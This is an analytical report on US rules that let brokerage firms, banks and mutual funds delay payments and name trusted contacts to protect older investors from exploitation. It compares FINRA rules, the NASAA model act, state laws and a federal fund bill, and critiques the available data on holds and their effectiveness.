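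FINRA bases its case for the benefits on the reasonable belief that a more familiar term would make customers more comfortable naming someone, that more contacts would help firms intervene, and that this would improve the chances of preventing losses. It gives no estimate of the losses that contacts have prevented since 2018.

People who work in the field mostly agree that contacts are useful. Long and Mierswa (2026) say firms especially value being able to talk to someone the client trusts while they halt a doubtful transaction. CFP Board, FPA and NAPFA, three financial planning organizations, call the provision a "critical safety net". PIABA's members say they frequently represent people whose losses firms could have prevented or reduced with holds and calls to trusted contacts. The agreement between lawyers who bring claims against firms and consultants who advise firms is some evidence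 that contacts are useful. But these are professional judgments, and none of the three letters includes a count of cases in which a call did or didn't stop a loss.

Comparing customers who have a trusted contact with customers who don't would not show whether naming one reduces losses. Customers with a contact are more likely to deal with a broker, who might spot fraud without calling anyone. They may also be more cautious or have closer families. Any of these differences could lower their losses even if no firm ever called a contact.

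A large firm could run a fairer test by urging a random half of its customers without a trusted contact to name one, then comparing the two halves' losses over the next few years. The test would need a very large number of customers, because about 3% of the investors in the 2024 survey said they had lost money to investment fraud in the past year, and a trusted contact would prevent only some of those losses. The firm could learn something sooner and more cheaply by recording, for each call to a trusted contact, whether the contact answered, what they said, and whether the money left the account.

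### A new name and one contact for every account

FINRA (2026) included both changes to Rule 4512 in the package of rules it filed with the SEC on August 13. The first would let firms say "emergency contact" instead of "trusted contact person". Under the version FINRA published for comment in January, a firm's procedures and training materials would have to make clear that the two terms have the same meaning and carry the same obligations.

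Two trade groups, SIFMA (2026) and the Financial Services Institute (FSI, 2026), support the new term, and SIFMA expects it to increase designations because clients will understand it more easily. Long and Mierswa think that some customers associate "trusted" with "trustee" and fear losing control of their accounts. They add that a customer may know more people she would want a firm to call in an emergency than people she would describe as trusted with her finances. The person she names should also be less likely to think he has gained power over her money.

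NASAA doubts that a familiar term like "emergency contact" will help much by itself, and it worries that customers will think it refers only to medical emergencies. A customer may want the hospital to call someone without wanting that person to hear that she is sending money to a stranger. NASAA therefore wants firms to explain clearly in writing when they might call the contact, whichever term they use. PIABA sees no problem as long as firms tell customers that the terms are interchangeable and use them consistently.

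NASAA's concern about confusion has some merit, since examiners have already found firms that fail to provide the written statement. A live-in caregiver is a natural choice for a medical emergency because she is in the house, but she could also be exploiting the customer. The new name could lead more customers to name a contact, but if they never read what the contact is for, they may choose less suitable people.

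The survey only partly supports SIFMA on uptake. Half of those without a contact said they were willing to name one when the researchers used the existing term, so the term is not what stops them. A better label might persuade some of the other half, who were unwilling or unsure. It might also be noticed by customers who would otherwise skip an optional line on a form and later say that nobody had asked them. Neither SIFMA nor Long and Mierswa offer data on this. A firm could get some in a few weeks by showing each label to a random half of its new customers and comparing how many fill in the line.

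The second change concerns customers with several accounts. Rule 4512 applies to each account separately, and FINRA has found that some customers name a contact on one account and overlook the others. A firm can already ask about all of a customer's accounts in one letter if it identifies each one. FINRA's proposal would let the customer's choice also cover future accounts, if the firm also lets her choose account by account.

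SIFMA supports naming one contact for all of a client's accounts because, it argues, thieves exploit the client, not the account. But it wants each firm to choose between that option and a separate contact for each account, rather than having to offer both. Some firms' systems record contacts by client and others by account, and building both could be expensive. Choosing one would be simpler for firms, but a customer with a family trust and a personal account may have a good reason to want a different contact for each.

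NASAA objects that a contact named for all future accounts may be out of date by the time a customer opens a new one. Suppose a woman names her husband in 2027 for all her present and future accounts, divorces him in 2029, and opens a new account in 2030. Under the current rule, the firm must ask her for a contact when she opens the account, which gives her a chance to replace him. Under the proposal, the firm could apply her old choice to the new account and discuss her money with her former husband. NASAA wants firms to ask customers to confirm their contacts at least once a year, and PIABA also recommends a yearly review because of divorces, deaths and marriages. Firms could avoid the problem in this example with little effort by showing the contact's name on the form for each new account and asking whether it is still right.

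SIFMA sees another risk to adoption in the proposed Rule 2166, which covers delays for suspected fraud against customers of any age. The January draft would require a firm to notify the trusted contact each time it delays a payment, unless the contact is unavailable or under suspicion. SIFMA says that telling the customer alone resolves many of these cases, and that customers who find the extra call intrusive may become less willing to name anyone. This is plausible. A 40-year-old may resent a firm telling her father about a delayed wire that turns out to be the deposit on a house. PIABA complains instead that firms call contacts too seldom. Both could be right, since a call that protects an 80-year-old's savings may only annoy a younger customer who would have listened to the firm anyway.

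## What do state and federal laws add to FINRA's rule?

Rule 2165 protects a brokerage firm from three of FINRA's rules. It doesn't stop a customer from suing over a delayed wire, and it doesn't cover firms that FINRA doesn't regulate. State legislatures can deal with both problems, and NASAA wrote a model act for them. Congress has protected trained staff who report their suspicions. In November 2026 it also passed a bill that would let mutual funds delay payments. How long a firm may delay a payment, and whom it must tell, therefore depends partly on where the customer lives and what kind of company holds her money.

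### The NASAA model act

A NASAA working group wrote the act in 2015, and NASAA's members adopted it on January 22, 2016. The act has no legal authority of its own, according to JD Supra's *NASAA Adopts Model Act on the Prevention of Financial Exploitation*, and takes effect only where a state adopts it by statute or regulation. NASAA (2016) expected each state to adjust some terms, such as the title of its securities regulator.

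The act protects "eligible adults", meaning everyone aged 65 or older and any younger person whom the state's adult-protection law covers. Rule 2165 covers a younger customer only if the firm reasonably believes that the customer has an impairment. COMPLY, a compliance-services company, notes that a firm may also delay a payment from an account if an eligible adult is a beneficiary rather than the owner. A trust that pays for a widow's care could qualify.

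The act covers investment advisers as well as brokerage firms. Advisers manage portfolios or give investment advice for a fee, and they answer to the SEC or the states instead of FINRA, so Rule 2165 doesn't protect them. A brokerage firm usually holds the assets of an adviser's clients and could place a hold itself, but the adviser is the one who knows them.

Within these firms, the act applies to "qualified individuals", who include brokers, their counterparts at advisory firms, and anyone in a supervisory, compliance or legal role. A qualified individual who reasonably believes that exploitation may have occurred or been attempted must promptly notify both APS and the state securities regulator. The broker who hears a man coaching his customer on the phone therefore has his own legal duty to report, even though FINRA's rule doesn't let him place a hold. The word "may" also makes this threshold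 lower than FINRA's.

Once notified, Adult Protective Services (APS) can visit the customer and arrange help, while the securities regulator can examine the firm and discipline a broker found to have stolen from the customer.

A qualified individual who has the same suspicion may notify a third party whom the customer previously designated, unless that person is a suspect. The act does not require this notification. It also does not require the firm to ask customers to designate anyone, whereas Rule 4512 does.

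A firm may delay a disbursement if it has started an internal review and reasonably believes that the payment may result in exploitation. Within two business days of the request, the firm must send written notice of the delay and the reason for it to everyone authorized to transact business on the account, except anyone suspected of exploitation. It must notify the two agencies by the same deadline and give them the results of its review within seven business days of the request.

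The delay ends when the firm decides that the payment won't result in exploitation, or after 15 business days, whichever comes first. Either agency can ask the firm to extend the delay to 25 business days. A longer delay requires a court order, which the agencies, the firm or another interested party can request.

Firms and staff who follow these steps in good faith and with reasonable care are immune from civil and administrative liability for the report, the call to the designated person, or the delay. FINRA can promise not to enforce its own rules, but only a law can remove a customer's right to sue. A state that adopts the act by regulation may be unable to grant full immunity, because regulators have only the powers that a legislature gives them. Despite the immunity, a customer can still sue by arguing that the firm did not take reasonable care.

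Finally, the firm must give APS and law enforcement the records relevant to the suspected exploitation, either with its report or when they ask. These can include older records as well as records of the suspicious request. Three years of statements could show a nephew withdrawing a little more each month, whereas a single $60,000 wire might look like a loan.

The main differences from FINRA's rule are these:

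| | NASAA model act | FINRA Rule 2165 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment advisers | Covered | Not covered |
| Report to authorities | Required on suspicion, with or without a delay | Optional, but necessary for a hold beyond day 25 |
| What the firm may stop | Disbursements only | Disbursements and transactions |
| Longest hold without an agency's request or a court order | 15 business days | 55 business days |
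| Longest hold at an agency's request | 25 business days | No stated limit |
| Notice to the trusted contact | Optional | Required, with exceptions |
| Protection for the firm | Immunity from civil and administrative liability, from the state law that adopts the act | Safe harbor from three FINRA rules |

The reporting duty is probably the most important difference. Under Rule 2165, a firm can hold a customer's money for five weeks before it has to tell anyone in government. Under the model act, it must tell two agencies within two business days. Early reporting helps the customer if the firm's suspicion is right. It also discourages the firm from using holds to keep customers who want to leave, because it must report each hold to the regulator. The disadvantage is that an innocent relative may be reported to both agencies before the firm has looked at evidence that could clear him, such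 as receipts.

### When a state law and FINRA's rule both apply

A firm must follow a mandatory state reporting law whether or not it uses Rule 2165. Holds are optional under both the model act and the FINRA rule, so a firm that wants protection under both has to meet both sets of conditions. In practice, it follows the earlier deadline or the narrower power wherever the two differ. A firm can report sooner or release the money earlier than Rule 2165 requires without breaking the rule.

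Suppose the 84-year-old widower lives in a state that has adopted the model act word for word. His nephew asked on a Monday to sell a closed fund and wire himself the $60,000. Under FINRA's rule alone, the compliance officer could wait until day 16 to contact APS. Under the model act, she must notify APS and the securities regulator by Wednesday and report her findings by the Wednesday after that.

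She must also write to the widower, because the telephone call that satisfies FINRA doesn't satisfy the model act.

By day 15 she needs a request from one of the agencies to continue the hold, even if her review has convinced her that the nephew is stealing. On day 25 she needs a court order. FINRA's rule would let her keep the hold for longer, but she would no longer have immunity under the state act. She would do better to ask the agencies about a court order in the second or third week.

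The model act covers only disbursements, so it gives no immunity for refusing to sell the fund. The officer can rely on Rule 2165 to hold the sale, but if the fund falls 10% in the meantime, the nephew could bring a claim in his uncle's name and the state act would offer no defense. This is awkward because holding the sale preserves the widower's place in the closed fund.

A national firm could write separate procedures for each state or apply one strict set everywhere. A single set is easier to teach, but the firm would give up some of FINRA's longer hold periods in states that allow them.

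### How the states vary

South Carolina's governor announced in 2021 that his state had joined 31 others with similar legislation, according to EIN Presswire's *Gov. Henry McMaster Signs Bill to Protect Vulnerable Adults from Financial Exploitation*. That total of 32 is now five years old, and it includes all states with similar laws, not just those that copied the NASAA text. South Carolina's own law differs from that text in several ways.

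The 2021 figure is not a reliable count for 2026, because legislatures have passed more laws since then, some of which cover only banks, and others are still considering bills. Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill 738 Printer's Number 1867* (2026), which would add provisions on financial exploitation to the state's older-adult protection law, was still being amended on June 30, 2026. Counts of narrower powers are lower. FINRA, for example, counted 22 states that allowed holds on transactions in early 2022.

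South Carolina's law covers people aged 55 and older. It lets banks, credit unions and other financial service companies decline a suspicious transaction as well as delay or report it. They may hold a disbursement for up to 30 days, with limited extensions, while the authorities investigate. The law gives firms more power than the model act does, and it makes reporting optional where the model act requires it.

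A healthy 58-year-old in South Carolina might order an $80,000 wire to someone she met online. If her brokerage firm falls within the state law, it may delay the payment and claim immunity. FINRA's Rule 2165 doesn't cover her, so it wouldn't protect the firm for that delay. FINRA is unlikely to discipline a firm for using a power that a state statute expressly grants, but the firm would be relying on FINRA's restraint, as firms everywhere did before 2018.

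If she moved to a state that had copied the model act, she would probably lose the protection altogether, because a romance scam alone is unlikely to bring a healthy 58-year-old under an adult-protection law.

A newer Maryland law, which took effect on October 1, 2026, lets banks and credit unions place holds of 15 business days, and in some cases 25, for customers aged 65 and older and other vulnerable adults. WMAR's *Maryland law gives banks and credit unions power to pause suspicious transactions* reports that Judith Boivin testified for the law after losing about $600,000. A man posing as a law-enforcement officer persuaded her over three months to empty her retirement and savings accounts. Her bank suspected a scam but could not stop her, and she didn't believe the warning because she thought she was helping the FBI.

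Boivin thinks earlier action by the bank could have changed the outcome. A hold might have given the bank time to reach a relative, though five weeks is much shorter than the three months the scammer kept her convinced. Her case also shows why having separate laws for each industry leaves gaps. The scammer told her to liquidate all her accounts, and someone in her position could have money at a bank, a brokerage firm and a mutual fund company, each with different powers to stop her.

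WMAR also reports that a local credit union had saved a member $80,000 by pausing a wire for a mortgage transaction, which the member wanted to send to an individual instead of the title company. The credit union's trade association told the story in support of the law, but the story suggests that some institutions already paused payments without such a law. A statute adds most when staff suspect fraud but their lawyers tell them they can't act.

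Florida passed its own bank law in 2024. Banks that delay a disbursement must send written notice to everyone authorized to use the account and any trusted contact, except suspects, and they are immune from liability if they act in good faith. WLRN's *DeSantis signs bill targeting the financial exploitation of seniors* (2024) quotes the legislature's reason for protecting older people "regardless of diminished capacity or other disability", which is that they have had longer to accumulate money, so thieves have more reason to target them. That is a better argument for an age threshold than assuming judgment fails at 65. It also gives some support to South Carolina's choice of 55, since people in their late fifties often have large savings and little time left to replace them.

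### The Senior Safe Act

Congress passed the Senior Safe Act in May 2018 as part of a larger banking law. It protects people who report suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or older to authorities, including APS, law enforcement, and state and federal financial regulators. The act covers banks, credit unions, insurers, brokerage firms, investment advisers and transfer agents (companies that keep a fund's shareholder records and process requests to cash in shares).

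Neither a customer nor a regulator can hold an employee liable for reporting exploitation in good faith and with reasonable care, provided the employee was first trained in how to identify and report it. The training must also cover the customer's privacy. The employee must hold a supervisory, compliance or legal position, or deal with customers as a broker, investment adviser representative or insurance agent. The firm gets the same protection if the employee was trained before making the report.

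Unlike Rule 2165, this gives firms a reason to train staff even if they never intend to place a hold.

The federal Senior Safe Act makes the biggest difference where state law leaves reporting optional. An officer in such a state might worry that the widower's nephew would accuse her of breaching his uncle's privacy, and the act removes most of that worry if she has been trained. In a state that has adopted the model act, she already has immunity under state law, although the federal protection may still help if she made a mistake under the state statute.

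The act protects only reports to government agencies, so it doesn't cover a call to the widower's daughter. It doesn't require anyone to report, and it leaves out impaired adults under 65. It also doesn't authorize a firm to stop a payment, so an officer could report a theft in progress with full federal protection and still have to decide under other laws whether to send the money. A trade group pointed out this lack of authority in support of the new mutual fund bill, according to *House passes bipartisan bill to shield seniors from investment fraud* (Almazora, 2026).

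### Mutual funds and the seven-day deadline

Mutual funds pool investors' money and let investors redeem their shares, or sell them back to the fund. The Investment Company Act of 1940 generally requires a fund to pay within seven days of a redemption request, which protects investors from a fund that tries to hold on to their money.

If an investor bought her fund shares through a brokerage firm, the firm can use Rule 2165 to hold her order before it reaches the fund. But many people open accounts directly with a fund company, without a broker. When a scammer persuades one of them to redeem everything, the request goes to the fund or its transfer agent, and the seven-day federal deadline for payment begins. A state law that permits a longer delay doesn't clearly excuse the fund from that deadline.

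The SEC's staff addressed the problem in 2018 with a no-action letter, a letter in which staff state that they won't recommend enforcement against a company that acts in a described way. A compliance department can cite it, but it expresses the staff's position and doesn't change the statute. The SEC can withdraw it, and a court hearing an investor's lawsuit doesn't have to follow it. A fund that relies on such a letter to delay a redemption therefore has weaker legal protection than one authorized by an act of Congress.

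The Financial Exploitation Prevention Act, H.R. 2478, would amend the Investment Company Act of 1940 to let mutual funds delay redemptions. The House passed it 414-2 on June 25, 2026, with two Republicans opposed (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 25, 2026*, 2026). The Senate approved it by unanimous consent on November 18. The House had passed a nearly identical bill 419-0 in 2023, but the Senate never passed it (Almazora, *Senate passes elder fraud bill letting mutual funds pause redemptions*, 2026).

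It is uncertain whether H.R. 2478 has become law. The president signed five bills on December 2 and another on December 3, according to The White House's *Congressional Bills H.R. 2302, H.R. 2400, H.R. 5254, H.R. 7834* (2026) and The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). H.R. 2478 was not among them or the bills he signed on November 20 and 23, but he could have signed it on another day. A bill also becomes law without a signature if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. The ten days start when Congress delivers the bill to him, which can be well after the final vote.

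Some of the numbers used to promote the bill are doubtful. Senator Bill Hagerty, who introduced the Senate version, said that scammers exploit one in five American seniors "each year" and take roughly $3 billion. Investment Company Institute's *Bipartisan Bill Would Help Safeguard Seniors' Retirement Savings* (2026) instead says that one in five Americans over 65 "has been a victim". About 60 million Americans are 65 or older, so Hagerty's version would mean 12 million victims a year losing an average of $250 each. He seems to have mistaken the share of seniors who have ever been victims for an annual rate, and paired it with a total that counts only reported losses.

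### How the fund bill would work

The *Financial Exploitation Prevention Act of 2025*, as passed by the U.S. House of Representatives, lets a mutual fund and its transfer agent opt in by notifying the SEC. They must then ask each individual investor who holds an account directly with the fund to name at least one adult they may contact, and explain in writing when they might do so. The reasons for contact resemble those in Rule 4512. A fund that doesn't opt in has none of these duties under the bill, whereas Rule 4512 applies to every brokerage firm.

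A fund that opts in may delay payment for up to 15 business days if it reasonably believes that the investor is a "specified adult" and that, in connection with the redemption, someone has exploited her, is exploiting her, or has tried to. "Specified adult" has essentially the same meaning as in FINRA's rule. But the bill leaves out exploitation that "will be attempted", which FINRA's rule covers, so a fund might hesitate to delay a redemption that seems to be preparation for a later theft.

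The fund may extend the delay by 10 business days if it still holds that belief. To do so, it must make a reasonable effort to notify the investor's contacts in writing within two days of that determination, unless it suspects them. It must also start an internal review. A state regulator, another agency with jurisdiction or a court can also extend the delay, and the bill sets no limit on such extensions.

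The bill requires the notice and the review only for the 10-day extension. Read literally, it would allow a fund to keep an investor's money for three weeks without doing either, whereas Rule 2165 requires both within days of a hold. A fund has reason to investigate sooner, because it can't otherwise know whether to release the money, but the bill leaves this to the fund's own procedures.

The bill also doesn't expressly require the fund to tell the investor about the delay when it begins. If the fund extends the delay, it must include records of the withheld money in the investor's next required account statement, which could arrive weeks later. Most investors would call when their money didn't arrive, but an 80-year-old whose caregiver handles her calls might not, and FINRA's rule would serve her better.

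The bill also does not make the 25 days conditional on a report to APS or the securities regulator, though it requires procedures for reporting exploitation, which may lead to reports. A fund must keep records of each delay, give them to the SEC on request, and warn investors in its prospectus or a related disclosure document that it may postpone their redemptions.

The fund bill also differs from Rule 2165 in what the investor holds during the delay. Under Rule 2165, a brokerage firm can hold the order to sell, so the customer keeps her shares. The fund bill's wording implies that the fund has already cashed in the shares. It postpones the payment "upon redemption", and during an extension the fund must keep the amount in a demand deposit account, which works like a checking account. The fund's procedures must also cover whether to release the proceeds or reinvest them if the review supports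 its suspicion.

Suppose a scammer persuades an investor to redeem 600 fund shares at $100 each. The fund redeems the shares but delays paying out the $60,000, and it confirms the fraud five weeks later, when the price has risen to $105. Reinvesting the $60,000 buys about 571 shares, so she has lost 29 shares, worth about $3,000, and may owe tax on the original redemption. This is far better than losing $60,000, and she would have gained if the price had fallen. But if the fund had been able to refuse the redemption, she would have kept all 600 shares.

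The bill would remove the conflict with the seven-day deadline, but it contains no immunity clause, so an investor could still sue a fund over a mistaken delay unless a state law protected the fund. The model act might not, because it covers brokerage firms and investment advisers and doesn't mention transfer agents. The bill also doesn't define "financial exploitation", even though the power to delay payments depends on that term. A fund could reasonably use FINRA's definition, but it would have to decide for itself whether to do so.

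Congress may return to these questions. The bill gives the SEC one year from enactment to recommend further changes to laws and regulations, after consulting FINRA, NASAA and several federal banking and market regulators.

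## How often do firms place holds, and how long do cases take?

There appears to be no national count of the holds that US brokerage firms place. State securities regulators count the reports that firms send them, and in early 2020 FINRA surveyed its member firms about whether they had ever placed a hold and how long their cases took. Both sets of figures are useful but easy to overinterpret.

Counting cases is difficult partly because the numbers of suspicions, reports and holds can differ. In the widower's case, the compliance officer suspected one nephew, reported him to two agencies under the model act, and held two instructions, the sale and the wire. If the nephew had withdrawn his request when the broker telephoned, there would have been one suspicion, perhaps two reports, and no hold.

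### What state regulators count

In 2018, firms in states with laws based on the model act sent securities regulators 426 reports and delayed 57 disbursements, according to NASAA. For 2019, ThinkAdvisor's *State Securities Regulators See Spike in Unregistered Advisor Cases* (2020) gives 709 reports and 92 delays from 18 of the 28 jurisdictions that had such laws by then.

NASAA publishes a separate series on complaints about financial misconduct against older investors. InvestmentNews' *State regulators flexed enforcement muscle in 2019* gives that year's complaints, and NASAA gives those for 2024.

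| Year | What regulators counted | Number | Investigations | Enforcement actions | Delayed disbursements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Firms' reports under model-act laws | 426 | 81 | 32 | 57 |
| 2019 | Firms' reports under model-act laws | 709 | 233 | 15 | 92 |
| 2019 | Complaints about abuse of seniors | 607 | 486 | 208 | – |
| 2024 | Complaints about misconduct against older investors | 3,613 | 1,652 | 53 | – |
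| 2025 | Complaints about misconduct against older investors | 4,690 | 1,977 | 158 | – |
| 2025 | Firms' reports under model-act laws | over 8,300 | – | – | – |

Only the first two rows allow a comparison of holds with reports. The number of delays was 13% of the number of reports in both years (57 delays and 426 reports, then 92 and 709). The model act requires reports with or without a delay, so some reports will concern money that left months earlier, and others a customer who hasn't asked for anything yet. The 13% therefore doesn't show that firms let the other 87% of suspicious payments go. It isn't quite a share of reports either, because one report can cover two delayed payments.

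The ratio also leaves out unreported holds. Some states' laws protect firms that report voluntarily but don't require them to report, so a firm there could place a hold without telling the securities regulator.

By 2025 the number of reports had passed 8,300, according to NASAA, nearly twelve times the 2019 figure. Some of that growth must come from new laws, since 35 states have adopted the model act in whole or in part, in addition to three that already had similar statutes (NASAA 2025). More regulators may also have supplied figures. The 2019 count of reports covered 18 jurisdictions, while 49 US jurisdictions answered NASAA's enforcement survey for 2023. The rest of the growth could come from more exploitation, better detection, or firms reporting weaker suspicions, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

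If delays still came to 13% of reports, there would have been about 1,100 in 2025. That is a guess based on two early years, before FINRA extended Rule 2165 to transactions and allowed longer holds. NASAA asked state regulators about the laws again in 2020 and 2021. Regulators in several states said firms were using the laws to delay payments, but NASAA's summary of their answers doesn't include the number of delays.

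### The 2020 survey

FINRA sent an anonymous survey to all its member firms in the first quarter of 2020, two years after Rule 2165 took effect. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 20-34* (2020) breaks down the replies by the number of brokers at each firm:

| Brokers at the firm | All member firms | Firms that replied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 150 | 3,153 | 141 |
| 151 to 499 | 198 | 12 |
| 500 or more | 168 | 24 |
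| Not stated | 0 | 61 |
| Total | 3,519 | 238 |

About 190 firms answered each of the main survey questions. Thirty-one had placed a hold under Rule 2165, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2021), which contains FINRA's fullest account of the results. They included 84% of the large firms that answered (roughly 20) and 6% of all the others (roughly 10). FINRA's examiners had seen the same pattern in 2019. Some firms told the examiners they didn't use the rule because they feared lawsuits over holds or over their judgment that someone was exploiting a customer.

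The published results count firms that had ever placed a hold, so a firm with one hold counts the same as a firm with 500. Large firms also tend to have more customers, so the share of firms that use holds probably understates the share of customers whose firm would place one.

The University of Pittsburgh's securities arbitration clinic told FINRA not to rely on the survey. It argued that the firms that answered stood to gain from longer holds and didn't have to support their claims, and that the 238 replies were too few and unrepresentative. FINRA replied that the survey was one of several ways it had gathered views, that the replies were "mostly representative" by size of firm, and that the response rate was a lower bound because the rule isn't relevant to every member.

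FINRA is right about the response rate. About 7% of all members responded, but many brokerage firms have no retail customers. In its 2026 notice, FINRA counts at least 1,135 firms that do. If all the replies came from those firms, about 21% of them responded.

The clinic's claim about firm size is weaker. Large firms made up 5% of the membership and 10% of the replies, though a quarter of the firms that replied didn't give their size. Large firms place most holds, so hearing from more of them is an advantage in a study of holds. But the clinic's first two objections still apply. Firms that had dealt with a frustrating case had more reason to fill in the form, and nobody checked the answers against the firms' files.

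### How long the firms' cases took

The best-known result is that about 53% of respondents had been unable to resolve a matter within 25 business days, which was then the longest hold a firm could place on its own authority. A reader who knows that about 190 firms answered each main question could take this to mean 100 firms. It actually means 17, because FINRA counted only firms that had placed a hold. (Seventeen of 31 is 55%, so perhaps 32 firms answered this question.)

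FINRA then asked those firms how long their longer matters took on average. About 35% said 26 to 50 days and about 59% said 51 to 100 days. These percentages fit 6 and 10 firms out of 17, so the evidence on long cases comes from about 17 firms, each giving one rough average.

These are shares of firms, so they don't show what share of cases ran long. Suppose one firm has placed 200 holds and resolved all but one within a week, with the last taking 80 days. Another has placed a single hold, which also took 80 days. Both would report being unable to resolve a matter in time, and both would choose 51 to 100 days as the average for their longer matters. The survey would show that 100% of these firms had a slow case, although only 2 of their 201 cases were slow.

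FINRA itself makes this mistake in its 2026 notice, which concludes from the survey that most matters end within the current maximum of 55 business days. The published survey results can't show this because they don't give the number of cases. The conclusion may well be true, since the brokerage firm Edward Jones told FINRA that it can often settle a suspected case quickly by calling the trusted contact or using other tools.

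In the same notice, FINRA estimates that "about 28 percent of member firms" face matters that take more than 50 days, but it doesn't show the calculation. The obvious calculation is to multiply the 53% of firms that had a matter longer than 25 days by the 59% of those firms whose average was over 50 days, which gives 31%. Multiplying 59% by 47% gives 28%, but 47% is the share of firms that had not had a matter longer than 25 days. FINRA may have used the wrong percentage or worked from figures it hasn't published.

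However it was calculated, 28% looks too low for firms that had placed holds. Ten of those 31 firms (32%) reported an average above 50 days, so each must have had at least one matter longer than 50 days. The other seven firms with longer matters could have had one too, even if their averages were lower, so the true share among the 31 is between 32% and 55%. For "member firms" in general, 28% is far too high on this evidence, since ten firms are only about 5% of the roughly 190 that answered a typical question.

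The unit is also unclear, because the 2021 filing gives the two ranges in "days" while the 2026 notice says "business days". Business days seem more likely, because a range starting at 26 begins just after the limit of 25 business days. If some firms answered in calendar days, their 51 to 100 days would be only about 36 to 71 business days. Even in business days, the 51 to 100 range starts below today's limit of 55, so it doesn't show how many firms had cases that would outlast a hold under the present rule.

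These answers also don't show how long the customers' money was frozen. In 2020 a firm could hold a payment for up to 25 business days on its own authority, yet ten firms said that their longer matters took at least twice that on average. A state agency or court may have extended some of those holds. FINRA has also said that a firm may sometimes continue a hold after the safe harbor expires if circumstances beyond its control prevent it from resolving the matter. In other cases the firm may have released the money while the investigation continued.

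### What the firms were waiting for

The most common reason for taking more than 25 business days was that a state agency, such as APS, or a court was still considering the matter, and a firm can't make APS work faster. Other firms had customers who didn't believe anyone was exploiting them, or who didn't answer inquiries, which a firm can follow up on.

The National Adult Protective Services Association (NAPSA), which represents APS programs, told FINRA that the average APS investigation took 52.6 days. If those are calendar days, that is about 38 business days. The officer in the widower's case reported the nephew on business day 16, so an investigation of average length would have ended on about day 54, one day before her hold expired. If she had waited until day 25 to report him, it would have ended on about day 63, after the hold expired.

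The widower's case would probably take longer than average. NAPSA's figure covers every kind of case, including physical abuse and self-neglect. The association gives no separate average for financial cases, but says they are often the most complex and that some stay open for more than a year. Edward Jones added that some APS agencies lack the staff to review cases quickly, yet hesitate to ask for a longer hold until they have decided whether exploitation took place. An agency with a long backlog may therefore let a hold expire just because it hasn't looked at the case.

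SIFMA's *FINRA Regulatory Notice 26-02*, a letter commenting on FINRA's 2026 proposals, supports longer holds because dealing with APS and other agencies can take longer than the present limit. It also asks FINRA to require firms to contact the agencies about an extension every 45 days instead of every 30. To support the 45-day interval, it cites SIFMA members' "collective experiences" with under-resourced agencies, which suggest that more frequent contact would be disruptive. Such experiences can show that agencies are often slow, but not what share of holds involve slow cases.

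### Why there is no national total

Firms don't routinely report their Rule 2165 holds to FINRA, so the records stay with each firm unless an examiner requests them. FINRA's 2021 filing describes four holds that stopped losses of between $10,000 and $200,000, but it doesn't give the total number of holds that firms had placed.

Even a complete count of Rule 2165 holds would miss delays made outside the rule. FINRA understands that some firms stop payments under clauses in their account agreements, which can cover customers of any age. A firm might also act only under a state law, such as when it delays a wire for a healthy 58-year-old in South Carolina. State totals would include some of these delays, but also delays by investment advisers. Adding state totals to the Rule 2165 count would count a hold twice whenever a firm had used both the rule and a state law.

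Hold counts also leave out suspicious requests that firms resolve without a hold. Commenters told FINRA that a firm can settle some matters quickly after placing a hold by explaining to the customer that the request fits a well-known scam. The same explanation may also work before the firm places one. If the 80-year-old with the $300,000 wire listens to her broker and hangs up on the scammer, the firm has protected her and has no hold to record. A low count may therefore reflect skill at these conversations, neglect, or an absence of suspicious requests.

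### What a useful dataset would record

A firm would start by recording each suspicious request, whether or not it placed a hold. For each one, it would note the date, the amount, the customer's age group, whether the instruction was a transaction or a disbursement, and whether the firm suspected a stranger, a relative or a power-of-attorney agent. It would then record whether it called the customer and the trusted contact, whether it placed a hold, and under which rule, law or contract.

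The dates matter most for measuring delay. The firm should separately record when it reported the case, when the agency replied, when the hold ended and when the investigation ended. It should also record why the hold ended. If a firm releases a payment on day 55 because the rule's time limit has expired, an analyst who looks only at the length of the hold will think the case took 55 days, when it may have gone on for another six months.

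The outcome of a case is the hardest information to collect, because a firm knows whether it sent the money but often not whether its suspicion was right. Firms told NASAA's reviewers that they would like state agencies to follow up on their reports, even when the agencies can't share details of their investigations. Without at least a closing note from the agency, a firm can't tell from its records whether it stopped a theft or delayed a legitimate transaction for weeks.

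Firms should already have much of this information in the records they keep under Rule 2165. The published figures on how long slow cases take currently come from the recollections of 17 firms. FINRA could instead ask 20 large firms for the records of their last 100 holds each, with customers' names removed. It could then report the median length of those 2,000 holds and the share that lasted more than 15, 25 and 55 business days. To learn about requests that ended after a call, it would have to ask firms to start recording them.

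## Do holds and reporting laws reduce exploitation?

Brokerage firms don't share their records of holds, so the best evidence on whether these laws work comes from outside the firms. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) compared states that had adopted laws like the NASAA model act with states that hadn't, and estimated that the laws reduced reports of suspected exploitation by about 14%. The laws probably did some good, but the estimate is imprecise. The study's main measure also misses most of what a hold does, which is to stop a payment that someone has already requested.

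### How the study compared states

Thirty states had such laws by the end of 2020. Three adopted them before NASAA finished the model act, and the other 27 did so at various dates from 2016. Carlin and colleagues used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in places without a law from the change in places with one. For example, if reports rise from 1.0 to 1.5 a month in a county with a law, and from 1.0 to 1.7 in a similar county without one, the law's estimated effect is 0.2 fewer reports a month. Reports were rising across the country, so a "drop" in the study means fewer reports than there would have been without the law.

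The comparison is valid only if the two groups of counties would have followed the same trend without the laws, which can't be checked directly. Their trends were similar in the four years before adoption, and a state's income, elderly population and earlier rate of exploitation didn't predict whether or when it adopted a law. The test of whether a state adopted a law is weak because it has only 51 cases (the states and the District of Columbia).

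About three-quarters of the weight in the main estimate comes from comparing adopting states with states that had no such law by 2020, including New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois. Comparisons between early and late adopters show almost no effect. The paper's explanation is that if a law's effect grows with time, a state that adopted two years ago is a poor control for one adopting now. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on whether New York and the other states without a law are a fair comparison.

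The study counts suspicious activity reports, which banks, brokerage firms and money transmitters must file with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when a suspicious transaction involves at least $5,000. Since 2012, firms have been able to mark a report as elder financial exploitation. The average county had 1.3 such reports a month between 2014 and 2020, and about 80% of the monthly county counts were zero.

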